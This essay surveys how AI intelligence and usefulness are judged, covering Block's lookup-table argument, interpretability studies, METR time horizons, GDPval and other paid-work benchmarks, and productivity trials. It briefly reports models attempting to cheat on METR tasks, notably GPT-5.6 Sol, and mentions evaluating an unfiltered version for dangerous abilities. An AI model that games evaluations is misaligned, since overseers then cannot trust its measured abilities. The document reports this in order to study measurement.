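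The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested redefining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, which is meant to exclude the table. Block answered that accepting this definition means accepting his conclusion, because it makes intelligence depend on how the system produces its replies. He was right, since a limit on search or memory, though mild, is still a requirement on what happens inside the system.

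The claim that the machine has no intelligence of its own is harder to establish. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and credits its cleverness to the programmers. If it makes a good pun, one of them thought of that pun. He compares it with a man named Jones who seems to play brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once but only passes each one's moves on to the other.

Block responds to the objection that every machine owes its intelligence to the people who built it. He argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as children do although their parents raised them. He adds that it doesn't matter who made the machine's table. If the same table had come into being by accident, the machine would be no more intelligent, because its processing would be just as simple. But he admits he cannot say exactly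 what richer processing consists of.

*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) proposes stricter rules for the thought experiment. The table must be complete, and people must not have produced it by acting out every conversation in advance, so the programmers' wit can't explain the machine's replies. The table might instead be an optimised version of a computer model of a human mind, and the paper concludes that nobody can dismiss out of hand the possibility that the program is intelligent. This step is the least secure in Block's argument because the disagreement then depends on intuitions about an object unlike anything people have encountered.

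If Block's argument succeeds, it shows only that at least one way of producing replies doesn't count as intelligent, and it doesn't require an intelligent system to think as humans do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have a completely different psychology, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

### What intelligence is and what counts as evidence for it

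Porter (1997), a mailing-list post titled *Re: PHIL/AI: Humongous Lookup Table*, compares Turing's test to a thermometer. If the mercury rises when a thermometer is placed in a liquid, that is good evidence that the liquid is hot. But being hot is not the same as making mercury rise, and other things can make it rise. Similarly, sensible conversation can be good evidence of intelligence even if it isn't what intelligence consists of.

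Dennett defended the Turing test in 1985 as a quick probe. He argued that a short conversation directly samples only a few abilities, but a machine without many other abilities is very unlikely to pass if the judge can ask about anything. Shieber quotes Dennett's conclusion that the test is "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking".

Shieber illustrates the disagreement between Block and Dennett with two examples. A pupil can fake a cold, because having a cold means having an infection and not just coughing. Nobody can fake fluent Italian for an hour, because speaking it that well is fluency. Block thinks intelligence is more like having a cold, and Dennett thinks it is more like speaking Italian. Someone evaluating an AI system doesn't have to settle this, because a long, unrestricted test is strong evidence on either view, unless the system had a shortcut for passing it.

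Further tests can sometimes reveal that a system used a shortcut. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, give the example of two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. They recommend changing the conditions to find out which strategy a system uses. They also describe a study of simulated walking robots in which a simple rhythmic controller that ignored its sensors did about as well as learned controllers on standard benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers did much worse and the simple one kept working. Results alone were therefore enough to reveal a difference in method that the standard benchmarks had missed.

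### Two networks that draw the same skull

Block's machine is imaginary, but real networks can also produce the same results in different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the position of one pixel and computes its colour, and running it on every pixel produces the picture. The picture therefore shows the network's response to every possible input, a complete record that nobody can get from a language model.

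The original network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more of 15 as parents. The software then altered the networks behind the chosen pictures to make the next generation. The site set no target. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave a second network the same layout but random starting weights, and trained it conventionally to match the first network's colour at every pixel. The two networks' pictures look identical.

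The researchers could also draw each neuron's (network unit's) activations as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the intermediate pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the two halves don't become symmetric until the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues then varied individual weights. In the bred network, changing one weight could alter the height of the mouth and changing another could make the skull wink, but the picture still looked like a skull. Similar changes to the trained copy distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. The researchers call the copy an "imposter". They argue that a network so disorganised inside would have difficulty learning new faces, because it has not stored a general rule such as symmetry in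 one place for reuse.

The experiment shows that identical outputs can come from very different internal organisation. It is weaker evidence that the copy is less able to learn, because varying one weight at a time is not the same as training a network on a new picture. The bred network also had an advantage, since visitors had repeatedly chosen among altered versions of its ancestors. This may have favoured networks that change in sensible ways, while the copy had only one fixed target. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that conventional training always has this effect.

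Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large language models may have the same problem. In one of their examples, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but said in all three that three chickens, two ducks and four geese made ten animals. This suggests that it did not use one general method of addition. They acknowledge that such errors can fade as models grow, but argue that the disorder inside the models may remain.

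### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that makes good predictions has learned the law behind them. They took their example from astronomy. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict where the planets would be almost perfectly. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to many other problems. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to 1/r², where r is the distance between them.

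Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next positions of planets in simulated solar systems that followed Newton's laws. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. A network that had learned gravitation should have generalised well from those examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When they searched for a formula that matched its force predictions, they found a nonsensical law of gravity, and different parts of the data gave different laws.

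They call their general method an inductive bias probe, but it does not read activations as an ordinary probe does. It repeatedly trains a model on small invented datasets and examines how the model generalises from them. One application was the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers assigned each position a 0 or a 1 at random, trained the model on some examples and tested it on others. They calculated two scores:

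- R = the probability that the model gives the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same position.
- D = the probability that it gives different answers for two sequences that lead to different positions.

A model that always answered 1 would score 100% on R and 0% on D, so both scores are needed. A model that learned the positions perfectly would score 100% on R and about 50% on D, because two different positions have the same random label half the time.

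The Othello models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, instead of by the whole board. That is enough for their original task of predicting legal moves, but it discards information that other tasks need. Across the study, models that did better on the inductive bias probe also did better when Vafa and colleagues trained them on new tasks that depended on the same underlying structure.

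All of this evidence comes from results, since it depends on the models' answers after further training. Two systems that score equally on one task may score differently on another because they learned different things. If a lookup table covered every possible input, there would be no second task on which it could score differently, but no real test comes close to covering every input.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to how Vafa and colleagues had set up their network. The setup divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own list of random numbers, which the network adjusted during training. At the start, the lists for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than the lists for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that even after training, the lists preserved the positions only roughly. The network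 therefore could not work out distances accurately, which left it little chance of learning a law that depends on distance.

Liu and colleagues gave the network exact coordinates, added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how far back it could look. They report that a network with a long history fitted an ellipse to the planet's path and continued the curve, much as Kepler did, while one that saw only the most recent positions learned to represent the forces, as Newton's method requires. The original failure therefore doesn't prove that transformers can't learn physical laws. The comparison also shows that a small design choice can determine which method a network learns for the same task.

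### Whether current models already have general intelligence

In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues judge general intelligence by performance. They call the evidence clear and conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

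Erika Johnson's report for UC San Diego describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use for general intelligence. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues think that leading language models meet the lowest two levels. The researchers do not require the superhuman level, which few people reach, and they argue that we judge general intelligence in people by the same kind of evidence.

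Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue that a system's intelligence should be judged by its internal processes. They updated their paper, *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, to answer the *Nature* commentary. They distinguish human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do, from human-like intelligence, which means thinking in a similar way. A system can have either without the other. They say Chen and colleagues concede that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose. In their view, a field that cannot explain its systems' abilities has no principled basis for deciding what to work on next.

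That is a good reason to study what happens inside the models, but it does not show that they lack intelligence. People recognised intelligence in one another long before anyone knew about neurons.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu have a better argument about exposure. Like Chollet, they object that a score alone doesn't show how much of a system's performance comes from its capacity to learn and how much from what it saw in training. No one considers an adult unintelligent for not knowing a subject they have never studied. The objection weakens the comparison with people, because an examiner knows roughly how much a student could have read and that students learn in broadly similar ways, but can't assume either about a language model.

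Their own standard goes much further than this objection. They define "True Intelligence" by five features of a system's architecture, including the ability to combine information from a body's senses and a knowledge structure that the system can revise without retraining. They leave open whether having all five would be enough. Block's argument excludes only a system that merely looks up its answers, which current models are far too small to do for open conversation, so it doesn't support such a list. A system without a body that could solve unfamiliar problems in every field would fail their standard, but that alone would be a poor reason to call it unintelligent.

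The objection about exposure is easier to test, because researchers can give models tasks that differ from their training material. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite models' very low initial scores on ARC-AGI-2. Scores have since risen steeply, but training on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise.

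## From test scores to work with real impact

An employer choosing an AI system needs to know whether it can do the work, not whether it thinks, and test scores have often been a poor guide to that. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that by 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. Researchers have since built tests that are closer to real work, and some have skipped tests and measured what people produce with AI.

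### Construct validity

A score is a good guide to an ability only if the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into the phenomenon it targets, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is reasoning through several mathematical steps, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the stored one. A high score supports a claim about reasoning only if the problems require reasoning and the metric rewards it.

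Psychologists distinguish several aspects of construct validity. A test has content validity if its tasks cover every important part of the phenomenon, predictive validity if its scores forecast later performance, and ecological validity if it resembles the setting that people care about. A test can do well on the first and badly on the other two. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on it does not predict how the model will do with larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

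Slight changes to a test can show that it measured something narrower than its name suggests. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a test of analogical reasoning on which OpenAI's GPT-3 did better than people. A typical question asks how to change pqrs if abc changes to abd. Mitchell and Martha Lewis asked the same kind of question with a reordered alphabet, or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while the GPT models did substantially worse. GPT-3's original score was therefore a poor predictor of how well it would handle unfamiliar analogies.

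Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers' judgements were fairly uncertain, because pairs who read the same article agreed only moderately. The sample ends in 2024, before most of the tests resembling real work that are described below.

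Even a valid test may not show how much a gain is worth. In *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues that a higher score usually indicates a better model, but that a small increase in score might reflect a large increase in capability, or a large increase in score a small one in capability. In making scientific breakthroughs, for example, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally matters far more than any later improvement in the success rate. Lewis concludes that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot measure how fast AI is progressing.

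### Timed tasks

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure progress more meaningfully by how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model runs. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

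METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation measures it:

1. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
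3. It puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten hours to twenty. It can be written as

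chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s),

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance is exactly one half.

OpenAI's GPT-5 makes a good example. METR's first report on it gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on to a web forum. An 80% chance requires (25/137)^s to equal 1/4, which gives a steepness of about 0.81. The curve then predicts the following:

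| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon, which matters to anyone who needs it to succeed more than half the time. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5 would have a 99% chance of success only on tasks of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

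The curve shows averages across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular two-hour task would learn more by giving it to the model several times than by consulting the horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, before its November 2026 update, METR's chart of these horizons showed a doubling time of four months.

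### Why the longest horizons are the least certain

To find where a curve crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. The best models now complete so many of the long tasks that there are few they usually fail. Curves that cross 50% at 15 hours and at 60 hours may then fit the results almost equally well, because they differ mainly at lengths for which METR has few tasks. In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

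The uncertainty was already large below that limit. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, twice the previous leader's, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might have been real or a statistical artefact. Adding longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them, and one task in the original suite, code for matching payments across time zones and currencies, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes.

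The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. Accounting for the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. That makes sense, because if all the human times are twice as long as they should be, all the horizons double and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it had, that could change the doubling time.

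*The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) praises the care METR took over its tasks but calls human time a flawed measure of difficulty. The criticism has some merit, since a person needs much longer to multiply two ten-digit numbers than to follow a joke, while computers long found the joke harder. METR supports the measure with evidence from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), in which the time experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, and agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the individual steps. This supports human time as a measure of difficulty within METR's own collection of tasks. The same horizon may not apply to writing a novel or managing a team, and METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

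### Tidy tasks and untidy jobs

The main weakness of the time horizon as a guide to usefulness is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* reviews the differences that METR itself had listed. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. The model does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone, rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and seldom faces serious consequences for a single mistake. Witkin also argues that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample, and thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

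That goes too far, because a model that can finish a day's worth of well-specified programming is useful to programmers even if it can't do other work. But METR agrees with much of the criticism. It likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. For the recent model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat.

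METR has begun to test work that is harder to score. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 used five tasks, including a contest to train language models quickly and a set of conceptual arguments (METR, September 2026). Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that evaluation. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks than the original suite. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models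 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results suggest that judgement lags behind coding but is improving. Newsroom America relates the gap to training by reward, which works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in mathematics and programming, and is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue. Figures from developers' own offices also suggest that messy work is harder for the models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) calculates from these figures that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

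### Paid work

A more direct way to find out whether an AI system can do a job is to give it work that people get paid for. Two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 used such work, with very different results.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests models on tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan. The tasks took a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's without knowing which was which. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of cases. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

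*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 complete projects collected from freelancers, including product animations, architectural plans, video games and data analysis. On average, the freelancers spent about 29 hours on each project and earned about $630. The agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at launch, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

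GPT-5 matched or beat the professional on 38.8% of GDPval's tasks but completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. Since both studies tested GPT-5, differences between models cannot account for most of the gap.

The type of work explains part of the difference. GDPval consists largely of documents, slides and spreadsheets, which suit a system trained on text. Many of the freelance projects require video, sound or three-dimensional models, so an agent has to operate specialised software and notice when something looks wrong. A GDPval task also comes with the necessary background and requires one product in one attempt, so somebody has already decided what the document should contain.

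Whole projects also give errors more chances to ruin the result. Suppose a project has ten parts, an agent does each part acceptably 70% of the time, and errors in different parts are independent. The agent would complete only 2.8% of projects (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), but a benchmark that scored each part separately would report 70%. A client who wants to hand over the whole project would need the lower figure, while someone happy to check and repair a draft would learn more from the higher one.

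Neither benchmark measures everything that a worker does. GDPval leaves out the conversations in which a client explains and revises a request, and two of its expert graders reached the same verdict only about 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index covers work that freelancers can do remotely with little client contact, which excludes most jobs. Its all-or-nothing scoring also gives no credit for incomplete work, even if a freelancer could finish it in an hour.

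A newer benchmark tries to combine professional work with a realistic setting. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), which the analysis firm SemiAnalysis published in November, covers 11 fields, from chip design to law. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that in the finance tasks an agent has to find the information it needs among thousands of files, and that SemiAnalysis wants to replace GDPval's one-off documents with work of this kind. Each task has an eight-hour limit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 12%, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%, but every model scored zero in law.

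The three benchmarks ask for different things:

| Benchmark | What the system has to produce | What counts as success | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | One work product, with the background supplied | Experts rate it as good as a professional's, or better | 47.6% |
| Remote Labor Index | A complete freelance project | A reasonable client would accept it | 2.5% |
| GDPx | Long professional tasks in a realistic working environment | The agent completes the task | 12% |

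GDPx has weaknesses of its own. SemiAnalysis chose the fields where it expects AI to earn the most and excluded government, real estate and insurance, so the score does not represent the economy. Fourteen start-ups that sell training data to AI companies wrote the tasks, which gives them an interest in what developers train on next. Safety filters also lowered some scores by blocking the models' work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, GPT-6 Astra would have come first.

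### New knowledge

Unlike the tasks so far, open problems in mathematics have no known solution, so a model cannot have memorised one. A correct proof is also valuable whether a person or a model finds it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of such problems, many of them easy to state. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems.

Epoch AI distinguishes between the problems a model solves in one run with a fixed budget and those solved across all attempts on the problem set. The first result shows how productive a model is under stated conditions and allows a fair comparison with other models, while the second shows what AI has achieved so far, however many tries it took. The two can differ greatly. A model with a 2% chance of solving a certain problem on each independent attempt will probably fail in a single run, but it has an 87% chance of solving the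 problem at least once in a hundred attempts. That may be enough for someone who wants the theorem proved, but anyone comparing two models has to know how many attempts each one had.

Problems listed as "open" sometimes already have a solution that has been overlooked. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that the model had found published solutions he did not know about. This was useful, but it demonstrated skill at searching the literature, not at proving new theorems.

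The most ambitious claim so far, according to *AI #196*, a newsletter from November 2026, is that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Such a check can show that a proof is valid without anyone having to trust the system that wrote it, but people still need to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend.

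If the proof holds up, it would be a stronger demonstration of mathematical ability than any benchmark score. But a single success is hard to turn into a measurement, because it doesn't show how many other problems the system failed to solve, and because a person shares the credit with the model. Mathematics is also unusual in that a computer can verify a discovery soon after someone makes it, whereas it takes years to find out whether a proposed drug or economic policy works.

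### Effects on output

Economists and software researchers have measured how much more people produce when they use AI, rather than what AI can do alone. The best-known experiment is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025). Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 tasks from large software projects they had worked on for years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools, so the two groups of tasks should have been equally hard on average.

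Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed AI had cut that time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. People's impressions of how much AI helps them are therefore weak evidence, even when they are experts who have just finished the work.

The slowdown applies only to programmers who knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an AI to add, and who used tools from early 2025. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. For programmers who returned from the first study, AI seemed to reduce the time tasks took by 18%, with a plausible range from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For new participants, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with a range from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

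METR did not trust these estimates either, because by then many programmers were reluctant to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the experiment likely understated its benefit. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people who will work without them for comparison.

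Saving time on a task is also only the first step towards a result that customers would notice. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If testing, reviewing and deciding what to build take as long as before, faster coding mostly leaves more work waiting for those steps. Agents can also add to that work, because output that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

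### Impact as the final measure

Each of these measures drops an assumption that the previous one needed. A test score is evidence of usefulness only if the test predicts performance at work. A paid project removes much of that uncertainty, but it is useful only if the client needed it. A count of released programs measures usefulness only if somebody wants them. Measuring the final effect, such as cheaper goods or cured patients, requires no assumption of this kind. The final effect is also harder to inflate than a test score, which can rise because a system was trained on leaked questions. On this view, benchmarks are only estimates of real impact, which is what people wanted from AI in the first place.

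The argument is convincing as a claim about usefulness. In March 2025 METR observed that models could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as remote executive assistance, although their abilities were rising rapidly "in some sense". A company that planned its staffing around benchmark scores would have made an expensive mistake.

Impact is a much less satisfactory measure of a system's ability, partly because it arrives late. METR's first trial, published in July 2025, covered tools from early that year, and by the time METR had newer results, programmers had changed how they worked. Firms may also need years to reorganise around a new tool. If customers learn to use a model well while its weights stay the same, its impact grows without any change in its ability.

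Price and access also affect a model's impact. Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51.41 per GDPx task, while Gemini 4 Carbon cost $16.29 and scored only 1.1 points lower. Many buyers would sensibly choose the cheaper model, which could then have more impact despite being slightly less capable. At the time of the test, however, Google had opened Carbon only to selected cybersecurity teams. A simple program on a billion phones can have more impact on the economy than a highly capable model that nobody may use.

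When a programmer and an AI agent finish a project together, it is hard to separate the AI's contribution from the programmer's, because the result also depends on how well the programmer described the task, noticed errors and discarded bad suggestions. Two companies using the same model may get opposite results. A controlled experiment can estimate what the AI added for a particular group of people, but the estimate is specific to those people and that tool.

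Evaluators need to detect dangerous abilities, such as helping to design a biological weapon, before those abilities have real impact. A lack of harm so far is weak evidence that a model is safe, because safety filters may be blocking the ability, as they did in some of the GDPx fields, and someone may later remove or evade them. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received a "railfree" version alongside the final one. Evaluators of dangerous abilities have to use substitute tasks in controlled settings, so their conclusions depend on the construct validity of those tasks.

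## Progress that does not yet show in results

A system's effects on the world lag behind its abilities, and its test scores may lag too. Developers could have most of an intelligent system in place, or a network could have learned most of a method, before any score improves. In 2011 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Jared Wigmore argued that anyone building general intelligence should expect this. Researchers have since found methods forming inside small networks thousands of training steps before the networks' test results change.

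### Why a nearly complete system might do badly

Goertzel (2008) thought it fairly easy to tell when a machine has reached human-level intelligence, but much harder to judge how close an unfinished one is. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, tried to explain the difference. Earning a university degree under the same rules as other students would be convincing evidence that a machine had succeeded. People disagree much more about tests of partial progress, such as making coffee in a stranger's house, answering questions about a story or learning an unfamiliar video game. For each test, some researchers believe only a system well on the way to general intelligence could pass, while others believe a specialised program could.

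The argument has three steps:

1. General intelligence needs many parts working together, which Goertzel and Wigmore call cognitive synergy. Suppose that it needs ten. A system with eight of them is badly impaired, and a system with six or seven can hardly do anything.
2. For any single task, someone can build a simpler specialised program that does better than the incomplete system.
3. So every test of partial progress favours specialised programs over the system that is actually closer to general intelligence.

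They support the claim about specialised programs by suggesting that a part that must cooperate with many others has to be more complicated and is harder to build. This matched their experience with OpenCog, a design that combines several memory systems, each with its own way of learning.

Goertzel and Wigmore conclude that developers need not worry much about producing impressive intermediate results, since "2/3 of an AGI system may not be much use". They admit they have proved nothing and that the ten parts are only an illustration. The conclusion is convenient for anyone whose project has produced little. If they are right, a hopeless project and a nearly finished one would both do badly on tests, so poor results would no longer count against either.

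### Objections and replies

In the discussion under the post, Russell Wallace objected that a single test is of little use for a general system, and that a compound test of many different tasks would be better. Goertzel replied that different ways of weighting the tasks would rank different systems first, which is also the main difficulty with Legg and Hutter's formula. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that some pairs of systems may not be comparable. Goertzel also said that a collection of specialised programs would score higher on average than an incomplete general system across many known tasks.

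Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher, wanted to see how a system had acquired its skills. A system that could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen would interest him only if it also had a history of learning to do so. Goertzel answered that a programmer could build in the finished skill and have the system reveal it gradually. This would fool an observer who sees only the system's behaviour. Someone with checkpoints from a network's training would be much harder to fool, because they could also examine the weights at each stage.

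Josh Jordan suggested the Hutter Prize, a text-compression competition, as a way to measure progress. Goertzel replied that people could make small gains by adjusting existing compression programs and that a human-like mind would do very well, but that there might be no feasible progress in between. Language models have made this look doubtful. A program that predicts text well can also compress it well, by giving short codes to the words it expects, and developers have trained models to predict text better and better. Many of the intermediate models were useful.

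Goertzel accepted one kind of test, in which evaluators give several systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watch them learn. He predicted that most general systems would do very poorly until they reached a critical level of completeness, then jump in performance, then improve steadily. He also agreed that developers can measure progress within their own approach if they trust it. But he considered it hard to devise a measure based purely on a system's accomplishments, with no knowledge of what goes on inside it.

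### What general models have done to the argument

The forum post *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* lists six abilities that a general intelligence needs, including hierarchical planning, continual learning and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on more than a third of GDPval's tasks, so either the models have made more progress than the post claims, or a system that lacks important abilities can still do a lot. A defender of cognitive synergy could point out that GPT-5 almost never completed whole freelance projects. That pattern fits a system with missing abilities, but it is much milder than the collapse that Goertzel and Wigmore described.

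Recent results also count against the claim about specialised programs. On the first version of the ARC puzzles, Gemini 3 Deep Think has far outscored the specialised search program that led in 2020, although training on similar puzzles may have helped it. General models have also overtaken specialised programs at open-ended work such as answering questions about a story, one of Goertzel and Wigmore's own examples, but a calculator still multiplies more reliably than a language model.

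One likely reason is that Goertzel and Wigmore were thinking of parts that people design separately and then connect. Training instead adjusts a whole network to lower the loss, so most of what the network learns is useful for prediction long before training ends. This makes useful intermediate systems more likely, but some improvements inside the network may still not show up in a particular score.

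### How pass-or-fail scoring hides steady change

The arithmetic of the ten-part freelance project also applies to a ten-step test problem. A model that gets each step right with probability p solves the whole problem with probability p¹⁰. A researcher could instead add up the loss on each step, −ln p, which gives partial credit.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right | Total loss over ten steps |
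|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 5.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

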